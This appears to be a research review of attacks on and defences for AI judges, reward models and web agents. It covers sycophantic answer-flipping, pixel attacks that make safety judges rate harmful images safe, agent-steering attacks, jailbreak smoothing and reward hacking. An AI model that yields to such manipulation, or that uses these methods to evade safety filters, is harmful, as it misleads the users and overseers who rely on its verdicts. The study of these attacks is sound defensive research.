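A good adviser would yield more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, do this. The models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. Before each question, a note said, without giving a reason, that experts or a majority of respondents favoured one option. The notes came in three strengths, and the study collected 972,000 responses.

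The beneficial rate is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when the note favours the right option. The harmful rate is the share of right answers that it changes when the note favours the wrong option. The compliance asymmetry, $A$, is the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate. For GPT-4o on factual questions, the rates were 20.9% and 6.4%, so $A$ was about 3.3.

| Strongest notes, average of nine models | Factual questions | Moral questions |
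|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers abandoned | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Average asymmetry $A$ | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. The first row of the table gives a reason to doubt this. The moral questions came from the ETHICS benchmark, and the models agreed with its answer labels no more often than chance. If the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, a random half of those answers count as right. Harmful notes on these answers and helpful notes on the rest both push the model away from its first answer, so the two rates will be equal however well the model judges moral pressure.

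Kim and Flanigan take the low accuracy as a sign that moral questions give models a weaker basis for judging the pressure. They also repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, and $A$ stayed near 1. But in the published counts, even these shared answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. The labels or the conversion to two options may be faulty. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model scored 66.5% on ETHICS, while GPT-4o scored 48.6% in Kim and Flanigan's test.

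The strongest notes, which appealed only to authority or consensus, overturned about 37% of first answers on moral questions and about 34% on factual questions, counting both right and wrong first answers. The differences between models were far larger. On moral questions, the notes overturned 10.4% of right first answers from Llama-3.1-70B, 13.1% from GPT-4o and 68.2% from GPT-4o mini.

The notes overturned correct moral answers more often when the model was confident. Among correct answers to which a model gave more than 90% probability, they overturned 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. When the probability was below 50%, they overturned only 19.6% of correct moral answers. This seems to contradict the finding that ambiguous cases flip most, but the figures pool seven models. A model that is both very confident and very compliant could produce this pattern even if no single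 model flips more often when it is more confident.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning raised the average harmful rate on moral questions from 37.1% to 50.7%. With notes citing experts, GPT-4o's harmful rate was 10.0% without reasoning, 32.1% with short reasoning and 56.0% when it could reason at length. In most of the moral traces Kim and Flanigan examined, the model used the note as a premise. An instruction to ignore outside opinion unless evidence supported it reduced the harmful rate to 16.3%, but also reduced the beneficial rate to 17.2%.

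### Fixed edits and optimized attacks

Repeated or more elaborate pressure has larger effects than a single added sentence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 models that accept both images and text, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. When another language model supplied a false legal, historical or cultural justification, about 43% of moral judgments flipped. When a simulated user kept disagreeing for up to five turns, about 59% flipped at some point. Gemma-3-27B changed its judgment in about 90% of these conversations, and InternVL3-38B in about 14%. Five turns also give a model five chances to change its answer, and if the turns were independent, a 16% chance of changing at each one would produce the 59% average.

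None of these studies used the target model to improve its attacks. Kim and Flanigan used fixed templates. Gemini edited the Reddit posts according to fixed instructions, and no program tried several versions and kept the one that worked. Liu and colleagues say they did not try to maximize the success of their attacks. The flip rates therefore measure ordinary sensitivity to wording and pressure, and an attacker who searched for the most effective text would probably flip more verdicts.

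The Reddit results give some idea of how much an attacker could gain just by choosing among edits. Each surface edit flipped only about 7.5% of verdicts, but on about 41% of posts, at least one of the three surface edits flipped the verdict of at least one of the four models. Another 37.9% of posts flipped only when the point of view changed, leaving about 21% on which none of the five edits changed any model's verdict. An attacker facing a single model would find fewer flips, but could try thousands of edits instead of five.

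A short literature search found no study that optimizes text to flip a moral verdict. Researchers have already used gradients, evolutionary search and trained attackers against reward models and LLM judges, so methods are available. Ensuring that the edits don't change the correct verdict is harder. The easiest way to change a verdict is to change the facts, so an unrestricted search would soon add an insult or remove an apology. Two reviewers can check 100 posts for such changes, but a search may produce thousands of versions of each story. An automatic check would need a second model to identify the morally relevant details, and the attack could exploit that model's mistakes too.

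A user who dislikes a chat model's verdict on a quarrel can run a crude version of this search by retelling the story, leaving out a detail that counts against them, and asking again until the verdict favors them.

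## Altered images shown to multimodal judges

A multimodal judge is a language model that evaluates pictures as well as text. An attacker can alter the pixels it receives using projected gradient descent, with the same perturbation budget used to fool image classifiers. Attacks on these judges are the closest available comparison between perception and value judgment because only the question changes, from what a picture shows to how good or safe it is.

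### Seeing wrongly and valuing wrongly

Let $p(x)$ be what the model identifies in picture $x$, and let $g$ map that content to a value judgment, so that the verdict is $g(p(x))$. An attack corrupts perception if it changes $p(x)$ but not $g$. For example, a judge might misidentify a photograph of a wound as a bowl of cherries and rate it safe, which is the correct rating for cherries. An attack corrupts valuation if the judge still identifies the wound but now rates the photograph safe.

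An altered image can produce the same wrong verdict by changing what the model perceives or how it values what it perceives, so the verdict alone can't show which kind of attack took place. A researcher could ask the model to describe the altered image, then give the same model only that description and ask for a verdict. If the verdict is still wrong, misperception is enough to explain the error. If the description is accurate and the verdict based on it is right, the altered pixels must have affected the valuation. The model may not separate perception from valuation internally, but the test uses only its answers.

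### Raising the scores of generated images

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework called RobustMLLMJudge. Two judges, LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and Qwen2.5-VL (2025), both with 7 billion parameters, scored how well 750 images generated by DALL-E 3 matched the written descriptions they were made from. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 but could not change the description or the judge's instructions.

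The framework covers three ways of scoring. The first uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the described scene. The second splits the description into many small questions and counts the right answers. The third uses a rating that the model writes.

The strongest attack in the study, MGSIA, starts by having a language model turn the description into simple yes-or-no questions. For a black cat asleep on a piano, these might be whether there is a cat, whether it is black and whether it is on a piano. The attack then looks for the change $\delta$ to picture $v$ that minimizes

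$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log P(\text{Yes} \mid v+\delta,\, q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_k\left[\|h_k(v+\delta) - \mu_k\|^2\right]$$

The first term is small when the model answers "Yes" to every question $q$. In the second term, $h_k$ is the model's internal activity just before it answers a sample scoring prompt $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the average of that activity for pictures that truly scored high. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

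The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the attack. The percentages show the increase in score as a share of the gap between the original score and 100.

| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5 | Distance covered | Qwen2.5-VL | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole scene | 63.0 to 98.6 | 96% | 75.4 to 89.0 | 55% |
| Small yes-or-no questions | 87.4 to 98.1 | 85% | 82.4 to 96.6 | 81% |
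| Small questions, some multiple-choice | 84.8 to 94.0 | 60% | 87.8 to 96.6 | 72% |
| Rating, first prompt | 89.2 to 89.9 | 7% | 82.0 to 93.2 | 62% |
| Rating, second prompt | 84.3 to 88.3 | 26% | 83.4 to 94.6 | 67% |
| Rating, third prompt | 84.8 to 88.3 | 23% | 81.0 to 94.0 | 68% |

Random noise changed these averages by less than a point, so the rises come from the particular changes that the search found.

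Considered ratings were harder to shift than a quick answer about what is in the picture on LLaVA-1.5, but not clearly so on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, the score on the single question rose by 35.6 points and the ratings by only 0.7 to 4.0. On Qwen2.5-VL, the score on the single question rose by 13.6 points and the ratings by 11.2 to 13.0, which was a larger share of the possible rise.

The LLaVA-1.5 result is weak evidence too. The attack was tuned on yes-or-no questions, including the one behind the first row, and then had to transfer to rating prompts it had not used. The ratings also started at 84 to 89, which left less room to rise. These facts may not explain the whole gap, since the ratings moved a much smaller share of the way to their maximum, and a version tuned to produce a reply such as "100.0" instead of "Yes" raised two of the ratings by only 0.6 and 2.7 points. But LLaVA-1.5's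 ratings hardly responded to anything. None of the nine other attacks and distortions in the study moved them by more than 1.2 points, whereas blurring the pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL's ratings by 7 to 12.

The ratings and the single question measure much the same perceptual judgment, because whether a picture matches its description depends largely on what the picture shows. The comparison is therefore not really between perception and value. Many of the pictures probably did match their descriptions, so raising their scores wasn't much of an error.

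Cruder changes to the images had less effect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* that hand-made manipulations of images raised match scores for every judge they tested, and that pairwise comparisons were similarly vulnerable. But when Wang and colleagues tried black padding and boxes drawn around objects, average scores changed by less than 2 points and fell more often than they rose. Overlaying the description on the picture as translucent text worked better, but only on LLaVA-1.5's single question, where the score rose by 7.9 points.

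Pictures altered to fool the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL also raised the scores given by the 32-billion-parameter version, by 3.6 to 11.4 points. GPT-5's ratings rose by only 0.02 to 0.70 points. Rises this small have no practical importance, although Wang and colleagues count them as a successful transfer.

### Unsafe pictures judged safe

Wang and colleagues also attacked judges that decide whether a picture is safe to show. These results are easier to interpret because every picture tested was unsafe, so any rise in the safety score makes the judge less accurate. The table covers 750 pictures from HADES, a collection of harmful images. A score of 100 means entirely safe.

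| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Several questions about overall safety | 40.1 to 64.8 | 32.1 to 60.2 |
| One question about harmful content | 62.3 to 83.4 | 46.5 to 86.2 |
| Safety rules split into conditions | 59.6 to 60.6 | 81.8 to 98.7 |
| Rating, short prompt | 78.1 to 80.3 | 27.9 to 83.3 |
| Rating, prompt with a detailed policy | 71.3 to 77.2 | 11.2 to 54.9 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the two ratings rose by 55.4 and 43.7 points, more than any other score. This is the opposite of what seemed likely from LLaVA-1.5's match scores. LLaVA-1.5's own ratings again barely changed, but it had rated these harmful pictures 78 and 71 out of 100 before the attack.

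The attack altered a harmful picture until the model answered "Yes" to questions about a description of an unrelated harmless scene. If this worked as intended, the model perceived something harmless and correctly classified it as safe, so the attack corrupted its perception rather than its judgment of what is acceptable. The result on the question about harmful content supports this reading. A "Yes" to that question means the picture is harmful, and the attack made "Yes" less likely, so it had not simply made the model more inclined to agree.

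Attempts to change the safety verdict directly had mixed results. Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 unsafe pictures from a second collection to make the model answer "Yes" to explicit questions about safety. This lowered three of the five safety scores, one of them by 39.9 points. Using questions about harmless scenes instead raised all five, by 18.0 to 59.6 points. The researchers suspect that any mention of safety activates the caution that developers trained into the model. However, optimizing for a full sentence that called the picture safe raised the short rating by 51.2 points.

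The second term of MGSIA acts on the model's activity just before the answer, where the coming verdict may already be represented alongside the contents of the picture. Used alone against Qwen2.5-VL on HADES, this term raised the short rating by 46.0 points, compared with 39.2 for the yes-or-no questions alone. Some of the damage may therefore occur without changing what the model perceives. The study doesn't report how the judges described the altered pictures, so its results don't show how much.

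### Steering an agent's choice

A web agent is a model that operates a browser for a user. If someone asks it to buy a Bluetooth speaker and eight products fit, the agent has to judge which is best. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control over one product's thumbnail and description, but no access to the agent's parameters. They altered the thumbnail to fool a set of public CLIP networks, which match images with text and resemble the image-reading part of many multimodal models. Another model repeatedly rewrote the description, using the agent's choices as feedback.

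An agent choosing at random among eight products would select the target 12.5% of the time. When both the text and the image were altered, GPT-4.1 selected it in 71% of 100 shopping trials and Qwen2.5-VL-32B in 41%. Altering the text alone accounted for most of this, with rates of 67% and 33%. Across four agents and two tasks, altering the image as well added 0 to 8 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues also tested altered images with the text unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL's selection rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 11.8% to 18.8%. If this test also had about 100 trials, chance could explain the rise for GPT-4.1. The altered thumbnails were meant to suggest a quality that shoppers often search for, such as a brand or a material. An agent that buys a table because it mistakes the surface for marble has misperceived the table, but its preference for marble may be sound.

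In the same study, Jiang and colleagues measured perception separately, using ordinary photographs. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they tried to make models describe a cat as a dog, an apple as an orange, and so on. They succeeded in 62.5% of cases on GPT-4.1, 70.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 30.0% on Pixtral-Large. The method evidently changes how models describe images far more reliably than it changes what they choose. This doesn't mean choices are inherently more robust, because the agent could still read an unaltered description of each product, and a product that seems to match the request must still beat seven others that do. The study comes close to separating perception from valuation, but the researchers did not ask the agents to describe the thumbnails that had swayed their choices.

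Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, found a route that may not require the agent to misperceive or revalue anything. Their attack, PRAC, targets agents that read the screen as a picture. These models use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to each word of the output. PRAC alters one product image, within 8/255, to maximize the average of

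$$\log \frac{\text{attention on the target product}}{\text{attention on the whole screenshot}}$$

The average covers the output words and the parts of the network that depend most on the screenshot. The search also averages over all positions on the page and varies the competing products, because a seller controls neither. The search requires access to the parameters of the model, or of the open model that a developer used to build the agent.

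Agents selected the target from five products on the page 20% of the time when its image was unaltered. PRAC raised the average rate to 83.7%, diverting about 80% of the choices that would have gone to other products. Although no product was the right answer, this is a failure of invariance because a change that shoppers would hardly notice should not decide the purchase. Against Qwen3-VL in one setting, PRAC achieved 93.3%, while a more conventional attack that optimized the agent's written reasoning achieved 60.2%.

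An earlier black-box method, *TRAP* (2025), also alters one candidate image so that an agent will pick it. In the same Qwen3-VL setting, Seip and Hein found that the agent selected *TRAP*'s images 12.6% of the time and unaltered ones 19.5% of the time. High success rates against web agents therefore still depend heavily on access to the model or on changes to the text.

PRAC's success shows that a choice can change because the model neglects the alternatives. The agent might describe the target accurately and value it as before, yet hardly consider the other four products. Selection rates alone can't confirm this, so a researcher would also have to ask the agent to describe and rate each product separately.

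### Scores from automated reviewers

Some scientific conferences now use AI-generated reviews. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) altered figures in 120 papers that human reviewers had rejected or leaned towards rejecting, and left the text unchanged. Three models with about 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, Janus-Pro and LLaVA-1.5) scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. The researchers then added up the changes in score across the eight aspects.

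The total rose by 9.2 to 14.1 points, depending on the model and the attack. This is a modest increase, since the largest possible rise is 72 (the paper gives 80). It averages 1.1 to 1.8 points per aspect, which could still move a borderline paper above an acceptance threshold.

Altered figures made for one of the three models also worked on the others. With projected gradient descent, the total score rose by 9.8 to 12.5 points on models that the attack had not used, and by 7.4 to 8.9 on larger models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. These gains are close to the 11.1 to 12.8 points for direct attacks, and they contrast with the negligible effect on GPT-5 in RobustMLLMJudge. The perturbations may exploit a weakness the models share, or almost any disturbance of the figures may raise the scores somewhat. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test with random noise of the same size, which would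 distinguish between these explanations.

The study also does not show whether the reviewers misread the figures. An altered chart might lead a model to misread the improvement as larger than it was, or to read the chart correctly but judge the result less critically. Asking the model to read values off the altered chart would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Pictures that change opinions

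The best evidence that an image can affect more than perception comes from Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*. Their attack needs pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the opinion the attacker wants, $r_t$, and one expressing the opposite, $r_o$. It changes picture $x$ by a small amount $h$ to minimize

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{f(r_t \mid x+h, q)}{f(r_t \mid x, q)} - \beta \log \frac{f(r_o \mid x+h, q)}{f(r_o \mid x, q)}\right)$$

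where $f(r \mid x, q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $r$ to question $q$ about picture $x$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The form is that of the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models. Developers use almost the same formula to train chat models directly on preferences, but they adjust the model's parameters, whereas this attack adjusts the pixels.

The table shows how often two models picked the attacker's preferred answer from two options, before and after the attack.

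| Opinion the attacker wants | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|
| A dislike of the city in the picture | 18.5% to 74.1% | 1.9% to 100.0% |
| War over peace, with both pictured | 27.3% to 67.3% | 14.6% to 78.2% |
| A desire for wealth | 46.0% to 89.0% | 50.0% to 92.5% |
| A desire for power | 56.0% to 97.5% | 43.5% to 89.0% |

The city result could reflect corrupted judgment or corrupted perception. One model called the unaltered scene bustling and bright. After the attack it called the city miserable, but it also mentioned piles of trash that were not in its first description, so it may have seen a dirtier city. The comparison of war and peace is more informative, because a model that prefers the soldiers has presumably recognized them. However, each of these two opinions was tested on a single picture, with about 50 questions.

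The 200 questions about wealth and 200 about power don't refer to the picture. Whether being rich would be rewarding doesn't depend on what a photograph shows, so misperceiving it can't easily explain the change. But the altered picture may work like a hidden instruction to play a character who loves money. A written instruction of that kind also raised LLaVA-1.5's rate, from 46.0% to 73.5%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a change in valuation from the visual equivalent of prompt injection. *VISOR++* (2025) explores a related possibility, using images optimized to have the same effect as adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity.

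This attack needed a larger budget than the others, 16/255. GPT-4o graded the models' free-form answers from 1 to 5 for how well they expressed the attacker's opinion. For the city picture and LLaVA-1.5, the average grade was 1.06 with the unaltered picture, 2.22 at 8/255 and 4.00 at 16/255. Lan and colleagues also made easily visible patterns that work on pictures that weren't used to make them. On LLaVA-1.5, one pattern covers a quarter of the picture and another forms a frame that takes up 44% of it.

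Pictures can change a model's moral verdicts without being optimized to do so. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that models make different moral decisions when a dilemma includes images than when it is only text. They attribute this to more intuitive responding that overrides the models' safer reasoning. Liu and colleagues, whose tests of conversational pressure appear above, also drew green ticks or red crosses on pictures of moral situations. On average, these icons flipped 12% to 13% of verdicts, depending on the moral domain. False justifications written into the picture flipped 23% to 26%, a little over half as many as similar justifications flipped when placed in the prompt.

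A tick in the corner doesn't hide any of the image, so the models probably still saw the same act but judged it differently. This makes the icons a plausible case of corrupted valuation, though a model might also interpret a tick as a sign that someone had approved the act. The attack still depends on perception, because the model has to detect the icon. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed only 2% of its verdicts when icons were added, perhaps because it didn't detect them, but it changed 91% when a user kept disagreeing in words.

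## Whether defences from vision carry over

Defences for image classifiers depend on the fact that a pixel value can change by a tiny amount and that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. In text, the smallest possible edit changes a whole character or word, and one word such as "not" can reverse the correct verdict. Adapting a vision defence to reward models or LLM judges therefore requires a substitute for the small pixel change and a reason to think that the correct judgment has stayed the same.

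### Adversarial training on text

For images, the training program searches within the budget for the most damaging change and trains on the changed image with its original label. Tamber and colleagues adapted this method to three kinds of model that score texts: dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models. A dense retriever converts a query and a passage separately into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores relevance by how closely they match. A reranker reads the query and the passage together. The models had between 110 million and 3 billion parameters.

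The training method most similar to those used in vision alters embeddings. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed slightly, as pixel values can. The method starts at a random point near the true embeddings, takes one gradient step that raises the loss, and trains the model on the result. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text.

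The other methods edit the text itself. One makes crude edits, such as swapped letters and repeated words. Another uses gradients to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score, and a third inserts an unrelated sentence. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and its edited version $\tilde{y}$, the training loss gains a penalty of the form

$$w \cdot \max\left(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

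where $w$ sets the strength of the training. The penalty applies only when the edit raises the score. Vision assumes that the correct answer stays exactly the same, but here the researchers only have to assume that a typing error or a stray sentence never makes a response better.

They used the larger search and the success criteria described earlier. One attack had no counterpart in the training. It swaps in words that another language model proposes to fit the context. The table gives success rates against the reward models, with the average number of search steps in brackets (failed searches count as 512 steps).

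| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
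| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| First four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training nearly tripled the work an attacker needs for crude edits and gradient-guided swaps, but it hardly stopped plausible swaps. Some of the successful attacks with plausible swaps may not show errors in the model's scoring. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attack starts from a passage about trees. After 113 plausible swaps, the passage mentions rats craving coffee, which is still a terrible answer but no longer irrelevant. A swap could also make a bad response correct by changing a wrong number in it, and the success criterion doesn't account for this.

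Training on embedding changes helped the reward model less than training on either kind of token edit. Even training on inserted sentences protected it better against crude edits. For the reranker, training on embedding changes again protected less against edits than training on either kind of token edit, but more than training on inserted sentences. For the retriever, it protected better against crude edits than training on gradient-guided swaps did. One likely reason for the weak results is that replacing a word moves its embedding to another word's, which may be much further than the training allowed. The method also used less compute than the vision defence, taking only one gradient step where Mądry and colleagues took seven on CIFAR-10. They found that single-step training could fail completely against stronger attacks.

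The retriever improved least under every type of training. After combined training, gradient-guided and plausible swaps still succeeded every time, and crude edits succeeded in 93.5% of cases. Against the reranker, gradient-guided swaps succeeded in 94.5% of cases, plausible swaps in 92.4% and crude edits in 80.8%.

Combined training did little harm to ordinary accuracy, lowering the reward model's average on two benchmarks by 0.4 points and slightly improving the retriever and the reranker. Robust image classifiers lose around 8 points on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary networks of the same design. The reward model's drop was smaller partly because Tamber and colleagues chose their standard training strength to minimize the ordinary loss on held-out data, whereas vision researchers usually accept lower accuracy in exchange for robustness.

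Scale alone did not substitute for adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork reward models trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as the researchers knew, without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally harder to attack than the 1-billion and 8-billion models, and inserted sentences worked more often on larger models.

### Transfer between attacks

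Training against one kind of attack often did little against another. When Tamber and colleagues trained the reranker on crude edits, the success rate of inserted sentences rose from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. Image classifiers have the same problem. A network trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value can fail against attacks that limit the total length of the change. The reward model was a partial exception, because training on inserted sentences also made it more resistant to edits.

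Whether paraphrase training appears to help depends on the test. Wu and colleagues found that it also made reward models more robust to edits unlike paraphrases, but those edits were fixed in advance. In the table above, where the attacker searches for inputs that work, paraphrase training made almost no difference to success rates.

A model may become more broadly robust if it trains against attacks that another model discovers. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacking model learns by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests without starting from templates, and a chat model trains against the results. This made the chat model robust to a wider range of attacks than training on fixed templates did. However, the chat model also began to refuse harmless requests involving fiction, role-play or games, because attackers often use the same framings. *CHASE* presents this as a trade-off of the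 defence. The problem could be worse for a model that gives moral verdicts, since hypothetical cases and stories are a normal way to ask a moral question.

### Chat models trained on robust reward models

A chat model can exploit a fragile reward model during training, so Tamber and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps at that stage. They trained chat models based on Llama-3.1-8B with reward models of the same size, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the chat models' responses to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

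With a KL penalty of 0.01, the chat model trained on the robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the one trained on the ordinary reward model, and lost 42.6%. With a penalty of 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. These gains are statistically significant but modest. The chat models trained on robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

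Reward models with stronger adversarial training predicted held-out preferences slightly less accurately than the ordinary reward model, but the chat models trained on them still won more comparisons than they lost. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons therefore does not fully show how well a reward model works as a training target. The retraining in Adv-RM also suggested this.

### Smoothing without Gaussian noise

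Randomized smoothing works on images because Gaussian noise turns an image and a slightly altered version of it into almost the same collection of noisy copies. Words are discrete, so Gaussian noise can't be added to them directly. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, call such noise "ill-defined for discrete data".

One substitute hides words at random. Suppose a text has $n$ words, the judge sees a random selection of $s$ of them, and the attacker has changed $d$. Whenever the selection misses all the changed words, the judge sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The probability of any verdict can therefore shift by at most the chance that the selection includes a changed word:

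$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

With two possible verdicts, the majority verdict is safe if its original share of the votes exceeds $0.5 + \Delta$. If the judge sees 5 words at a time from a 20-word text, $\Delta$ is 0.25 for one changed word, so the verdict needs more than 75% of the votes. It needs about 95% for two changed words, and no share is large enough for three. A useful certificate thus requires a judge that can reach the right verdict from a quarter of the words, which might be possible when identifying the topic of a news article but is unlikely when judging a quarrel.

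*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills the gaps with synonyms to preserve more of the meaning. It groups the resulting texts by meaning, keeps the largest group, and multiplies $\Delta$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how well the synonyms preserve the meaning. The guarantee therefore depends on that factor. A synonym of the attacker's word may differ from a synonym of the original word, so the judge may see different texts even when the selection misses the change.

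*AdaptDel* deletes words instead of masking them. Deletion changes the length of a text, so texts of different lengths can shrink to the same remainder, and the certificate can also cover insertions and deletions by the attacker. Longer texts usually tolerate more deletion, so Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length. They report that the typical certificate covers up to $10^{30}$ times as many altered texts as earlier ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, each extra replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million or more, so the improvement amounts to around five extra edits.

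Gaussian noise does work on embeddings, but Huang and colleagues point out that certificates for embeddings typically don't cover even a single edit to the text. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, used such noise as a practical defence against jailbreaks. They made ten noisy copies of the user's prompt and used a vote among them to choose each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, because a reply that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

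On Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023, an attack that appends an optimized string of tokens succeeded 94% of the time without the noise defence and 2% of the time with strong noise. The same noise was less effective against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in readable prose, reducing its success from 84.1% to 30.4%. Noise probably disrupts a finely tuned string much as it disrupts a faint pattern of pixels, while a misleading argument can still work after some distortion. The defence also made the model less useful, reducing the share of prompts on which it followed precise instructions from 47% to 27.5%. The attacks came from a public collection, so none was designed to get past this defence.

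### Certificates for models that read text and images

With a multimodal model, smoothing can at least add Gaussian noise to the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this while keeping the text fixed. Since the model writes sentences instead of choosing a label, a second language model sorts each reply into a category, such as harmful or harmless. The certificate guarantees that no change to the image within a certain distance alters the majority category. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies the same idea to a model that answers medical questions about images, again adding noise only to the image.

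The sorting model makes mistakes, and the certificate has to allow for them. If it misclassifies a share $\epsilon$ of replies and puts a share $q$ in the top category, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

With $q = 0.90$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, $p$ is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that $q$ safely underestimates $p$ whenever $q$ is above one half and the error rate is below one half. But the formula assumes equal error rates in both directions. Suppose 45% of replies are harmless and the sorter labels all of those correctly, but mislabels 20% of the harmful ones. It will then label 56% of replies harmless and certify a harmless majority when most replies are harmful. LLM judges often have unequal error rates like these.

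Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify against an attacker who changes both text and picture. They tested LLaVA-Guard, a model that decides whether content is safe, on 400 memes in which the picture and the words are harmless separately but unsafe together. Separate certificates for the picture and the text would therefore not help.

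This kind of proof is easier for text with a picture than for text alone. It requires finding the worst possible classifier, which is done by ranking noisy copies of the input by how much more likely the attack makes them. Gaussian noise gives every copy its own place in the ranking, but random word replacement produces large groups of ties, so finding the worst classifier becomes a packing problem. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) solves that problem for text alone. Adding a noisy picture breaks the ties, so Delattre and colleagues only need to solve one equation with one unknown.

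In the main test, the attacker could append tokens to the text and change the picture. On the 100 examples where at least one method certified anything, the combined certificate covered 3.07 appended tokens on average. With one appended token, it covered picture changes up to a length of 3.76. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet classifiers mostly at lengths of about 0.5 to 3.

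The figures are not comparable, because this certificate uses a threshold far below a majority vote. The system calls an input unsafe if the model would classify more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies as unsafe, or about one in 22,000. By the standard formula, with noise of strength 1, an input with exactly half its copies classified as unsafe has a certified radius of zero under majority voting and 3.9 under this threshold. Most of the reported radius therefore comes from the low threshold. The test uses 10,000 copies, and four classified as unsafe would be enough to flag an unattacked input with 99% confidence.

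A very sensitive threshold may be acceptable in a safety filter, where missing something harmful is usually worse than a false alarm. However, the filter may flag harmless content if noise happens to create something offensive. Delattre and colleagues checked that noise on the picture alone did not cause this problem, but found that replacing words throughout a text reduced accuracy. Such a threshold would also not suit a moral verdict on a quarrel, because wrongly blaming one person is no safer than wrongly blaming the other.

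Even so, the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker appends more tokens. With weaker noise, the system certified 38% of examples against a picture change of length 0.5 and three appended tokens, but almost none against five or more tokens. Each input took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, although a faster version with weaker guarantees took 44 seconds.

### When one word should change the verdict

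A certificate guarantees that the verdict stays the same for every input within the budget, which is desirable only if the correct verdict also stays the same. Researchers can shrink the budget for pictures until this is true, but the smallest budget that allows any change to text is one edit, which is enough to insert "not" or "never" and change the correct verdict.

In the invented airport story, the narrator "had promised" to drive a brother to the airport. Inserting "never" before "promised" reverses the meaning. A certificate covering one inserted word would prove that the judge gives both versions the same verdict. If the promise is what makes the narrator blameworthy, one of those verdicts must be wrong. A stronger certificate, covering more edits, would guarantee more such errors.

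A small certified budget can be a good sign, because some small edits should change the model's decision. When Delattre and colleagues let the attacker change any token instead of only appending some, the average certified budget was 0.33 tokens, or 1.02 with a text-only method. They explain that changing one or two tokens in an unsafe prompt is often enough to switch the model's decision. Some of these switches will be correct, but the certificate doesn't distinguish them from mistakes.

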